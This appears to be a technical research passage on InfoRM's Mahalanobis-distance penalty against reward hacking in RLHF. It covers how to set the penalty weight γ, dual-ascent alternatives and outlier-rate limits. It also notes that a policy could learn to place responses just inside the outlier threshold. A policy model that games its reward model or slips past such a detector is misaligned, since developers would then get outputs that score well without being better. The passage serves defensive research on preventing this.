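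Because the distance is not squared, the penalty added by each further standard deviation approaches γ but never exceeds it. If the reward rises steadily by 0.05 points per standard deviation in some direction and γ = 0.1, moving further adds more penalty than reward after about 6.5 standard deviations. If the reward rises by more than 0.1 points per standard deviation, moving further always adds more reward than penalty. For a linear decoder, the steepest slope equals the standard deviation of the rewards for ordinary responses, which could well be larger than 0.1. Since γ = 0.1 worked, this suggests that InfoRM's decoder flattens out far from familiar codes, or that hacked responses also move in directions that earn little reward.

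Miao and colleagues justify IBL as a form of pessimism. They assume the reward is linear in the code s, r = θᵀs, and that the true weights lie in a region within a certain distance of the estimated ones. The lowest reward that weights in this region can give is the estimated reward minus a multiple, γ, of the response's Mahalanobis distance. γ is the radius of the region, so it represents how wrong the reward model's weights could be.

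This interpretation suggests a rough formula for γ. For Bradley–Terry predictions close to 50%, and with codes that do not change during the estimate, the typical error in the weights is

√(2K/n)

where K is the number of code dimensions and n is the number of preference pairs. With K = 128 and 20,000 pairs, this is 0.11, surprisingly close to the recommended value. With 160,000 pairs it falls to 0.04. The agreement may be a coincidence, since InfoRM's decoder is not linear and its encoder learns from the same pairs. Still, the formula gives a reason to lower γ when the reward model has more data, and nothing in a fixed value of 0.1 would do that.

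IBL is derived from an objective that uses the one set of weights giving the lowest average reward over all responses. Miao and colleagues exchange the average and the minimum, which allows different worst-case weights for every response. This can only lower the result, so IBL restrains the policy more than the original objective requires at the same radius.

### Could a target replace γ?

The published tests use only fixed values of γ. Because the policy's responses keep changing during reinforcement learning, a natural alternative would be to set a limit on the average Mahalanobis distance, say 12, and update γ by dual ascent. The limit would not depend on the scale of the reward. This method would also handle steep rewards, since γ would keep rising until the average distance fell back to the limit.

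In the 2024 runs with a standard reward model, the outliers appeared within about 100 training steps, so the multiplier γ would have to react fast. If the average distance exceeds the limit by 1, a step size of 0.002 raises γ from zero to 0.1 in 50 updates. When the responses return to the ordinary distance of 11.3, γ falls back to zero in about 70 updates. This distance is far enough below the limit that γ avoids the very slow descent of β under a small information budget.

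A limit on the average still allows rare extremes. If 99% of responses are at the ordinary distance, the other 1% can be about 80 standard deviations away without breaking the limit. A limit on MOP, the share of responses that the outlier test flags, would catch a rise in outliers more directly. Reinforcement learning needs only a numerical reward, so the software could subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every flagged response and adjust that amount until MOP is at most, say, 2%. However, a response just inside the threshold would have no penalty, so the policy might learn to produce responses there.

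Choosing the limit is harder than enforcing it. A better response, like one that hacks the reward, should have a different code from the starting model's, because the code contains what the reward model has learned about quality. A limit that is too tight would therefore prevent improvement as well as reward hacking. The starting model's responses show what distance is ordinary, but the developer still has to compare policies trained at several limits to find out how much further a good policy should go.
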